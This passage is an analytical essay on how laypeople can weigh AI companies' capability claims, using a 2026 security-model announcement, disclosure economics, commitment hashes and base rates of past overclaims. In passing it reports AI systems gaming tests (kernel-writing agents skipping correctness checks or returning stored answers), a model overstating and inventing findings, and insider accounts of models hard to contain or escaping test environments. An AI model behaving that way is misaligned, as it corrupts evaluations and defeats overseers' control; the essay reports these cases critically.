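Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a layperson can choose between two experts without being able to judge the technical evidence. He listed five things to look at:

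- the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other side
- how many other experts agree
- what qualified people think of each expert, including formal credentials
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record

Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic and Stanislav Fort of Aisle are good experts to ask these questions about, because the other participants kept citing their experiments.

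A layperson who cannot follow the arguments can still see who answers objections. After Fort published his test, a critic pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD code after developers had fixed it. Fort called this a fair test. Aisle then ran six models three times each on both the original and the corrected code, and published the unflattering result that only one model was right every time. Carlini's team had disclosed some weaknesses in advance, including the disabled sandbox, but had no comparison with other companies' models to answer Fort's main objection. Fort does slightly better on this measure, though partly because Anthropic could not discuss most of its evidence.

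The number of experts who agree is useful only if they reached their opinions separately. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. Schneier, Marcus and Newport add little support to Fort's view because they were citing Aisle's own test. Grieco adds more to Carlini's, having used the model, though as a Glasswing partner.

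The two companies did agree at least once. Aisle reported a flaw in OpenSSL on 6 January 2026, and an Anthropic employee independently reported the same one. Aisle thinks the employee probably used Mythos. The matching reports are strong evidence that the flaw was real, and they also show that it could be found without Mythos.

Both men had earned the respect of people able to judge their work. Before he joined Anthropic, Carlini was well known among researchers for breaking other people's defences for machine-learning systems. Aisle quotes OpenSSL's chief technology officer praising the quality of its reports. Aisle chose that quotation, but OpenSSL's developers also put several of Aisle's fixes into their software, which they would be unlikely to do unless the fixes were good. Fort's opinion of his rival's work may be the most valuable appraisal. He wrote that the kind of results Anthropic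 described were real and called its exploits "genuinely sophisticated".

Each man works for a company that would benefit from his conclusion, so their interests give no reason to trust one over the other. But each is especially believable when he concedes something to the other side. Carlini's team had praised existing models' ability to find flaws, which made Mythos Preview sound less special. Fort wrote that the most inventive step in building an exploit was where "Mythos-class capability genuinely separates", though he expected other models to narrow the gap if they had proper tools. Both concessions suggest that Mythos Preview was ahead in exploiting flaws.

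Goldman thought that track records were often the best evidence, because laypeople can sometimes check them afterwards. People who know no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse arrives on the predicted day. Similarly, readers who cannot program can see whom developers credit for a software patch. Fort's record was excellent by that measure. His company, Aisle, had found 20 OpenSSL flaws across three consecutive security releases. He later reported that it had found six more in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, after Mythos had found only one there. Carlini's team had its own patched examples, and the hashes it published would let people check more of its record later.

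Those records show that both men's teams could find flaws. They are little evidence of whether either man could predict the effect on crime, which is a different skill. So a layperson had no good reason to defer to either of them on claim 5, the prediction of much more harm.

### What Aumann's theorem requires

A theorem by Robert Aumann seems to leave much less room for honest disagreement. He proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people must give an event the same probability if they start from the same prior (the same probabilities before either sees any private evidence), both update by the rules of probability, and have common knowledge of their current probabilities for the event. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. They do not have to show each other their evidence.

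The proof starts with the set of situations that are still possible given the common knowledge of an official and a practitioner. The official's private information divides this set into groups. The official must give the same probability, say 0.3, in every group, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability over the whole set is therefore also 0.3. By the same reasoning, the practitioner's number is also the probability over the whole set. They share a prior, so the whole set has only one probability, and the two numbers must be equal.

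John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how two people might reach agreement. If the number of possible situations is finite and the two take turns announcing their probabilities, they will end up with the same probability. The listener learns something about the speaker's private evidence from each announcement. Schneier did something similar when he worked out from the NSA's instructions what the agency probably knew.

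The participants in the Mythos dispute were far from meeting these conditions. They were often discussing different claims, so they had no single event to agree on. They also did not know one another's probabilities. Neither LeCun's "BS" nor Bailey's talk of cracking the cyber risk world open included a number. Even a number would have been hard to use if the listener suspected the speaker of selling something.

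Their priors probably differed too. A practitioner who has heard years of vendors' promises will start out doubtful about the next one, while a central banker who has lived through a financial crisis may start out expecting rare disasters. Philosophers disagree about whether two reasonable people must have the same prior. If reasonable people can have different priors, the theorem does not show that anyone in a lasting disagreement has been unreasonable.

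A reader who can question the experts can get closer to Aumann's conditions by giving them all the same precisely worded claim, with a deadline, and asking each for a probability and the evidence behind it. The experts should then hear each other's answers and be able to revise their own. If their probabilities stay far apart, they probably have different priors or do not trust each other. If an official and a security manager both answer 0.3 but still want different things, more tests of the model may not help, and they should compare their estimates of C and L.

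## Judge what the company showed and what it withheld

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it had thousands of vulnerability reports and chose a handful to publish. Outsiders could not inspect the rest, but they could ask what an honest company with a strong model would have published in the same position. By that test, only some of Anthropic's omissions look innocent.

### When silence is bad news

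Economists have worked out when buyers should treat a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose boxes hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, because buyers can count the apples later, but the label can be vague. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If it gives no number, they should assume the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best by printing the true number.

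In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide any of his data but cannot misreport it. He called the buyer's best attitude "extreme skepticism".

Suppose several companies have run a test on their AI models, and scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 are equally likely. If nobody publishes, readers assume each company scored the average, 50. Companies that scored 75 or 100 look better if they publish, so they do. Readers then know that the silent companies scored 0, 25 or 50, which averages 25, so those with 50 publish too. The average for the rest is now 12.5, so those with 25 also publish. Only companies that scored 0 gain nothing by publishing, so readers can correctly infer that a company that stays silent scored 0.

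This works only if publishing costs nothing, readers can check what the company publishes, and they know that it has a result to publish. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," which patients cannot check because "best" is too vague. In his model, buyers treat a claim that the seller will not guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. Readers can treat Anthropic's phrase "watershed moment for security" in the same way.

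### Why the rule fails for unpatched flaws

None of the three conditions held in April. Describing a software flaw before developers fix it helps attackers, so even a company with excellent results would have withheld most of them. The work was also expensive. Carlini and colleagues spent almost $20,000 searching OpenBSD and about $10,000 on FFmpeg, and skilled people still had to review the reports. Readers could not tell whether Anthropic had hidden a bad result, held back a good one for safety, or never run the test.

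Silence means much less under those conditions. Take 100 companies with the same spread of scores, and suppose that 50 of them cannot publish, either because it would be dangerous or because they never ran the test. Their models would score 50 on average. Among the other 50 companies, the ten with a score of 0 and the ten with 25 stay silent by choice. The average for all 70 silent companies is then:

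> (50 × 50 + 10 × 0 + 10 × 25) / 70 ≈ 39

Readers can't tell the weak companies that stay silent from the prudent ones, so silence lowers their estimate from 50 to 39, rather than to 0, as before. A company with a result of 25 does better by staying silent, and a company with 50 still does better by publishing, so no company has a reason to change course.

It therefore makes sense to judge each omission by how good the company's reason for it was. Anthropic had an excellent reason to leave out the details of unpatched flaws, so a reader can infer almost nothing about the model from their absence. It had no comparable reason to leave other companies' models out of its exploit tests. Publishing a rival's score would have given attackers little help, and Aisle compared many models, though on an easier task. This second omission should make a reader somewhat less confident in claim 4, that Mythos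 Preview was much better than other available models.

In July, Anthropic had results it could publish without endangering anyone. Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and had improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard encryption method. According to The Hacker News (2026), neither result affected systems in use, and Anthropic released two technical papers and materials for reproducing the work. Anthropic's code was expected to break a small version of HAWK in under four hours on one large server. HAWK's designers, who had good reason to look for a mistake, withdrew their proposal the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

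So Anthropic published the details once the safety reason for secrecy had gone, as you would expect if it had kept quiet in April out of prudence. But the attempt had succeeded, and outsiders would probably never have heard about a failed one.

### Whether holding the model back was a sign of sincerity

A company that cannot prove a claim directly can sometimes do something that would not be worth doing if the claim were false. Economists call this a costly signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 example, talented workers get more education to show employers what they can do. The signal works only if studying is harder for less talented workers, since otherwise all workers would get the same degree.

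Warranties can work similarly. Buyers cannot easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down. A promise to pay for every breakdown costs the maker little if the car is reliable and a lot if it is not. In general, if a company gains B from being believed, a signal is convincing when it costs the company less than B if the claim is true and more than B if it is false.

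Anthropic's defenders saw the restricted release as a signal of this kind, arguing that the company must have believed its own warning because it was giving up a lot of revenue. But withholding a model cannot show that it is excellent, because holding it back costs more if the model is good. Suppose a six-month delay loses $2 billion in sales if the model is as good as the company says, but only $100 million if it is mediocre, and that calling a model too dangerous to release brings publicity worth $500 million. A company with the mediocre model would gain $400 million by withholding it, while a company with the excellent model would lose $1.5 billion.

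Withholding a model can still be evidence of a company's motives if there is other evidence that the model is valuable. In the example, publicity alone would not persuade the company with the excellent model to wait, so it must have another reason. That reason could be fear of causing harm or, as Schneier suggested, a shortage of computing power. Anthropic gave up less than it would have under a permanent ban. Carlini and colleagues wrote in the announcement that the company eventually wanted its users to have models of this class "at scale", once it had better safeguards.

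The length of the delay also helps in judging why the company withheld the model. At the end of July, nearly four months after the announcement, the cryptography blog post *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) still described Mythos as unreleased. Withholding a model for publicity makes less sense as lost sales grow and attention fades, so the long wait counts somewhat against that explanation, but not against a shortage of computing power.

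Competitors can also copy the claim that a model is too dangerous to release. Schneier and Lie noted that OpenAI, "not to be outdone", had announced that its GPT-5.4-Cyber was too dangerous for the general public as well. Both companies may have been right, but the claim is easy to make, so it is weak evidence on its own.

On balance, the restricted release was modest evidence that Anthropic's leaders believed in the danger. It was hardly any evidence that they were correct.

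### Committing to a secret with a hash

Anthropic's technical post included hashes so that the company could later prove it had already written up flaws it could not yet show. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file or find two files that share a string. Publishing a hash therefore keeps the write-up secret while preventing the company from later swapping it for another.

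Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes, which they said stood for documents about browser attacks, a way past a smartphone's lock screen, weaknesses in encryption software and other findings. They promised to replace each hash with a link to its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. For flaws reported by 7 April, the deadline was 20 August at the latest. The hashes still had no links on 17 July, but the team was within its deadline if it had reported the flaws during the month of testing before the announcement.

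The deadline makes silence easier to interpret. Milgrom's sceptical buyer must be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something, and anyone can see when Anthropic hasn't revealed the contents behind a hash by its deadline. Without the hashes, Anthropic could have withheld an embarrassing finding and nobody outside the company would have known.

A hash proves very little until the company reveals the document. Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Even after the company reveals the document, the hash proves only that the document existed when the hash was published. Other people have to check that the flaw is real, and the hash cannot show that the model found it without help or that a rival model would have missed it. Fifteen documents are also a tiny sample of the thousands of flaws the company announced.

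In May, Anthropic went much further and opened a public ledger of hashes for flaws it had reported or planned to report. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied the opening figures of 1,596 reported flaws across 281 open-source projects to a security mailing list. Copies like this are useful because the company cannot revise them.

Anthropic's disclosure ledger had a poor start. Garrity reviewed it for the security company VulnCheck in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* and found no real updates about three weeks after it opened. Ten findings were still undisclosed after Anthropic's 90-day limit, and the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased in April was missing from the ledger.

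Anthropic kept updating the ledger, which by 2 November listed 7,349 entries, including the FreeBSD flaw (Anthropic, 2026). The company had reported 5,087 flaws, and developers had fixed 629 of them. Outside security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. This is good evidence for claim 1, that the model finds unknown flaws, but the figures cover all of Anthropic's models, not just Mythos Preview, and the confirmed findings include some flaws that other people had already reported. Nearly two-thirds of the reports had gone to developers without being checked by the outside firms.

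Anyone can check a revealed finding by downloading the document, computing its hash and comparing the result with the ledger. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash and marks abandoned findings as withdrawn, so it cannot quietly delete its mistakes. It also explained that some totals had fallen since October because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of its own.

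The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. Proving that a finding existed by a certain day requires a copy of the ledger that an outsider saved at the time.

### How much companies usually let outsiders check

AI companies often release too little information for readers to check their claims. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers in 2026 to see whether a reader could verify each one using only the information released with it. A reader could directly verify about 13 of them (21%). The most common obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and no access to the material needed to interpret it. Claims that readers can't verify may still be true. The audit was also a proof of concept with its own scoring scheme, so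 another auditor might get a different percentage.

Outside testing is uncommon as well. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, reviewed a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, dated from 2020 to 2026. Only eight included any third-party evaluation. Language models classified the reports, and no human checked the classifications, although a script confirmed that the quotations used to support them appeared in the reports. The review also excluded models without a linked paper, which are the least documented, so outside testing may be even rarer among open-weight models as a whole.

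The lack of outside tests matters less for open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them. Almost nobody could do that with Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's readers depended much more on what the company chose to report.

Türkoğlu's figures also show that Anthropic's failure to test rival models was ordinary. Only eight of the 40 reports described rerunning competing models under the same conditions, and 22 copied at least some of the competitors' scores from elsewhere. The omission is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was hiding an unfavourable result.

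Türkoğlu recommends that developers say what they have left out so that readers know which part they cannot check. Anthropic did this in April when it admitted that some of its claims were hard to verify.

OpenAI set a better example on 22 November 2026, when it published a record of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). It calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although the usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

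A series covering several years is harder to cherry-pick than one impressive score, and METR could do its own calculations without access to the models. The record also gave attackers nothing to use. But METR was analysing numbers that OpenAI had produced, and an outsider without OpenAI's code cannot repeat the measurement. Loss is also not a direct measure of what a model can do. Anthropic could have published a similar record in April, with the number of attempts, successes and failures for every model it tested, and dates but no details of the flaws.

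### What anonymous insiders can show

Two days after OpenAI published its loss record, Axios reported a warning backed by far less public evidence. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control". Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

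Some of the article's claims have much better support than others. Mills could point to public evidence that the companies' unreleased models were much more capable than their public ones. This evidence included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that had been open for more than 150 years. An Anthropic mathematician had presented the proof with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. A proof comes close to Grossman's ideal disclosure, because experts can check it without seeing the model and publishing it endangers nobody.

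The interviews are also good evidence of a serious dispute inside both companies. Two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same dispute, and neither company denied it in the replies Mills reported. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed a recent model's pretraining to improve security.

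The interviews cannot show how common the fear was. Worried employees have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones. If the two companies employed 10,000 people between them and only 1% thought the models were too dangerous to release, that would still be 100 people, about four times as many as Mills needed. Her sources were people "familiar with" the debates, so some may not have been employees.

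The claim that the models could not be controlled is harder still to assess. Readers do not know which sources had run the tests and which had heard about them from colleagues. If they were describing the same few incidents, two dozen accounts may contain little more information than two or three. The article does not give the number of trials or failures. In its most striking quotation, a researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". That is a prediction about future models, and Mills wrote that the internal models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

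Anonymity makes testimony more valuable in some ways and less in others. Unnamed employees can say things that might otherwise get them fired, and they gain no fame from a warning. But they also lose no reputation if they exaggerate, and readers cannot look up their expertise or past predictions. The reporter can check some of this, so readers are partly relying on her judgement and on Axios'. Named critics who resign over a warning give stronger evidence of their sincerity, but their resignation doesn't show that they are right.

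The companies' motives are less of a problem here than in April. Calling their models too dangerous to sell could flatter their engineers, but it could also frighten customers, investors and regulators. Both companies had a commercial reason to release their models, so the employees were arguing against their employers' immediate interests.

The companies could have made the insiders' claims much easier to check without revealing anything dangerous. For example, they could report how many times a model escaped a sealed-off test environment in 100 attempts, and how often the monitoring system missed the escape. They could also let an independent evaluator repeat the trials. An official can reasonably request those figures based on the Axios report alone, because the request places little burden on the companies. Two dozen anonymous interviews are not enough to justify ordering the companies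 to stop training, which would be far more disruptive.

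## Set a starting probability from past overclaims and underclaims

Readers who cannot check a company's new claim can still look up what became of earlier ones. Someone reading about Mythos Preview in April 2026, for example, should have based their initial trust in Anthropic's claims on how often earlier striking AI announcements had held up or proved exaggerated. A base rate is the share of comparable past cases that turned out a given way. It gives the reader a starting probability to raise or lower as evidence about the new case comes in.

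The arithmetic takes a minute. Choosing the cases is much harder, and the choice can change the answer completely.

### Which past cases are comparable

The Mythos announcement belongs to several groups. It was an AI company's claim about its own model, a warning that a model was too dangerous to release, a claim about computer security, and a statement by Anthropic. Each group has its own record, and there is no formula for choosing which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many members of a broad group have little in common with the new case, but a group narrow enough to resemble it closely may have only one or two members.

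It helps to group past cases by features that could make a claim more or less reliable, such as who scored the result, whether the model could have fooled the scoring, and whether outsiders could inspect the output. Readers should choose the group before they look up the outcomes. Otherwise, those who already think Mythos was hype, or who are already alarmed, will remember the announcements that support their view.

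For each case, the reader should write down the exact claim, who made it, what later evidence showed, and who checked. A claim held up if people outside the company could confirm it, and it was an overclaim if later evidence showed that it was exaggerated. If only the company has vouched for it, it stays unresolved, because otherwise companies would get credit for claims that nobody can check. The reader should grade the predicted consequence separately.

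### Five announcements and what became of them

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* reported that the company was worried about people misusing the larger versions, for example to automate deepfakes. OpenAI released larger versions in stages. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) said the company might change its plan to release the largest version if people maliciously used the one it had just published.

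OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November. According to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*, people surveyed by its partners at Cornell University had given that model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and anyone could now test the model. The claim about fluent writing therefore held up. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted".

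A warning can look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. That probably explains little of the GPT-2 outcome, because several outside researchers reproduced the work in whole or in part during 2019, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. But nine months was a short time to test the warning, and OpenAI had not said when it expected the misuse. It is fairest to conclude only that the harm had not appeared by November 2019.

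In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI made a claim that was much easier to test. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models to write kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics chips. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quoted the company as reporting kernels 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. A Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and noticed that the system had found a flaw in the testing code that let it skip the check for correct answers. An update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported that Sakana had admitted the problem by 24 February.

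Sakana's researchers later ran a system of the same kind on 200 tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). When they left out the tasks with such loopholes, the average fell to 1.49 times. Because this was a new run, we can't tell from it how much of the February claim was true, but it suggests that an overclaim can exaggerate a smaller, real improvement.

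On 19 July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. There was reason for suspicion, because OpenAI had not entered the competition and had evaluated the model itself, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported. OpenAI said in its announcement, which Willison quoted, that three former medallists had graded the proofs and awarded 35 points out of 42. Google DeepMind (2025) got the same score with its own model, but the Olympiad's coordinators had graded and certified that model's solutions.

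OpenAI's claim still held up, because outsiders could read the proofs. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that both companies' models had solved five of the six problems "without a single logical gap". The grade covers only the proofs. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that his organisation could not validate the methods, including the computing power used and any human involvement.

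The medal was also weaker evidence of a large advance than it seemed. Chen (2025), who had graded students' answers at the contest, called that year's first five problems "surprisingly accessible" in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, and 45 contestants tied on 35 points. Epoch AI argued that earlier models could already solve problems about as hard, and that the new models were mainly more reliable.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists online. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Weil deleted the post,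 and Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called the episode an embarrassing blunder.

Shortly before, the mathematician Mark Sellke had written more carefully that the problems were "listed as open", which was true. Finding forgotten papers is useful work, but Weil's rewording presented a good literature search as ten mathematical discoveries.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic said Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. It also disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings to the hackers and sometimes made them up.

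Outsiders could not confirm the percentage. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. SC Media listed such indicators, third-party validation and government statements as the usual corroboration for such a claim. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack methods, has an entry for the campaign, but almost every item in it cites the same source. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that Anthropic published indicators in September 2026, but these covered later activity and so cannot establish what happened in 2025.

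Anthropic had also predicted that the techniques would spread to other attackers, and some evidence supports this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further operations up to August 2026, although this is again the company's own evidence. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a policy paper that cites a joint assessment by British and American government testers, concluded that autonomous break-ins to weakly defended networks no longer required one of a few closed models. However, the spread of a capability does not show how much damage it does.

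| Announcement | Capability claimed | Who checked | Grade for capability | Grade for predicted consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Writes convincing text | Cornell researchers working with OpenAI; anyone after the full release | Held up | Misuse: no strong evidence by November 2019 |
| AI CUDA Engineer, February 2025 | Writes kernels 10 to 100 times faster | An outside user; later Sakana itself | Overclaim | Not graded |
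| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Scores 35 out of 42 | Epoch AI, from the published proofs | Held up | Not graded |
| GPT-5 and Erdős, October 2025 | Solved ten open problems | Bloom | Overclaim | Not graded |
| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | Did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in real attacks | Only Anthropic, on the public record | Unresolved | Spread to other attackers: partly supported, damage unknown |

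### How little five cases establish

Two of the four settled capability claims were overclaims, a rate of 50%. To see how uncertain that figure is, suppose that the true rate among all such announcements is p, and that these four are a random sample. The chance of finding at least two overclaims among them is one minus the chance of finding none or exactly one:

> 1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³

This probability falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.07, so a true rate below 7% would make the result surprising. By the same reasoning, a true rate above 93% would too. Any rate in between fits the evidence reasonably well, and statisticians call this range a 95% confidence interval. A reader who has studied all five cases can rule out only that AI companies almost always exaggerate their results or almost never do.

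Different comparison classes, drawn from the same five cases, give very different rates:

| Comparison class | Overclaims among settled cases | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five announcements | 2 of 4 | 50% | 7% to 93% |
| Announcements from 2025 | 2 of 3 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| OpenAI's announcements | 1 of 3 | 33% | 1% to 91% |
| Announcements that warned of danger | 0 of 1 | 0% | 0% to 98% |
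| Anthropic's announcements | None settled | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row, which covers the company that made the Mythos announcement, is empty. Someone could sound well informed by quoting the 67% or the 0%, but neither figure describes that company.

Regrading a single case can also change the rate. If good evidence showed that Anthropic had exaggerated the espionage campaign, the overall rate would rise to three in five, and if outsiders confirmed the report, it would fall to two in five. Grading Sellke's careful wording instead of Weil's would leave one overclaim in four. Adding cases would narrow the uncertainty slowly. Ten overclaims in 20 cases would give an interval of 27% to 73%, and it takes about 100 cases to narrow that to ten percentage points either way.

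The cases don't give a usable rate for predicted harms. Only two of the announcements came with a prediction that anyone could check. One had not come true after nine months, and the other has partly come true, but in a way that provides little evidence about damage.

### The record of people who expected too little

Doubters and forecasters can also be wrong, and their mistakes deserve the same scrutiny. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people had predicted how AI would do in 2025. Among the benchmarks, their forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, the set of security puzzles on which Mythos Preview later got a perfect score. The best score was 35% when they made their forecasts. The median forecaster expected it to reach 62% by the end of the year, and it reached 82%.

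Their forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in Python software, where the median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer, they predicted 60% and the best model reached 72.6%. Their forecasts for research engineering and difficult mathematics were almost exactly right. Overall, they were too low on two tests and too high on one, which is a good record for a year of fast change.

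The reasons for the Cybench error are relevant to Mythos. Epoch AI's reviewer concluded from some forecasters' explanations that some had not extended the existing trend. Many had also assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. Companies reported them anyway, and Anthropic later built a launch around its model's ability to attack software.

The same forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Those estimates implied about 1.5 increases on average, but all three happened. OpenAI assigned the ratings itself, so they are not an independent measure of danger. Still, the forecasters had underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biology. Epoch AI noted that biology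 experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, had made the same mistake in another study. In research by the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts had expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but a model did so in 2025.

These errors are more telling because the forecasters in the 2025 survey were hardly sceptics. Most had come to it through the AI Digest, which follows AI progress, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Yet they predicted that three leading AI companies would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public reaction, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. Forecasters who predict test scores well can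 still misjudge revenue and public reaction.

The biggest reversal was in mathematics. After the Olympiad, Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, saw "little reason to take on faith" that the companies' undisclosed techniques would work on other kinds of problem, which was reasonable given how little they had published. Ten months later, on 20 May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Nine leading mathematicians commented on its correctness and importance, and Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to a top journal "without any hesitation".

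OpenAI announced ten more advances on 1 August, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. The later models may not have used the Olympiad techniques, so Marcus's sentence may be correct as written, but anyone who read it as a forecast of slow progress would have been badly wrong.

Even Weil's false claim soon became nearly true. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and Liam Price had used AI to solve an open Erdős problem. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it in 1977. By 4 January, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different Erdős problem, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. An announcement that exaggerates what the current model does can still fairly describe a model released a few months later. A risk official has to prepare for both models, so believing the announcement early may do little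 harm.

### Why the remembered cases mislead

People remember these five announcements because they caused arguments, and claims that outsiders confirm seldom do, so the five are not a random sample. Suppose ten of 100 company announcements are overclaims. If commentators remember eight of those ten but only eight of the 90 claims that held up, half of the announcements they remember will be overclaims, although the true rate is 10%.

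There is also a bias in the other direction, because an exaggerated claim about a secret model, or about an attack whose victims are anonymous, may never be discovered. Outsiders caught Sakana because they could examine its kernels, and Bloom could correct Weil because the solutions GPT-5 had found were already in print. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the 50% figure could be too high or too low.

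Companies announce the problems their models have solved and rarely list the failures. A Google DeepMind team was unusually open when it reported in May 2026 that its best system had solved nine of 353 Erdős problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) provides a cleaner measure by reporting how five models did on the same 68 open problems, chosen by Bloom for their difficulty and importance. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four solved none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five in total, at a cost of more than $220,000.

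Those results show that an announcement of successes reveals little about how often the model succeeds, even though the announced breakthroughs are real. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic reported was the same kind of evidence. It proved that Mythos Preview could find such a flaw, but a bank would also want to know how many similar programs the model had searched without finding anything.

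Past rates of overclaiming and underclaiming may also stop applying as models change. GPT-2 was seven years old when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Sakana's published kernels came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also well out of date by then. Some kinds of overclaim should become rarer. For example, companies can now have a computer check a mathematical proof, which leaves much less room for an honest mistake.

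Better models can also produce more convincing false results. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) tested newer models on the kind of task on which Sakana had overclaimed. One setup using GPT-5.2 seemed to make programs 5.34 times faster on average, but the figure fell to 2.85 after the researchers removed solutions that cheated or merely called existing library code. Programs that returned a stored answer instead of computing one came mostly from GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, apparently because writing one that passes the test takes skill. Telling a weaker model not to cheat did not reliably reduce cheating.

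### A starting probability for Mythos

A reader in April 2026 could use all five cases and the forecasters' record for 2025, but not the mathematical results that came later in 2026. The starting probability for later announcements should take those results into account, and they should raise it considerably for a mathematical claim that comes with a computer-checked proof.

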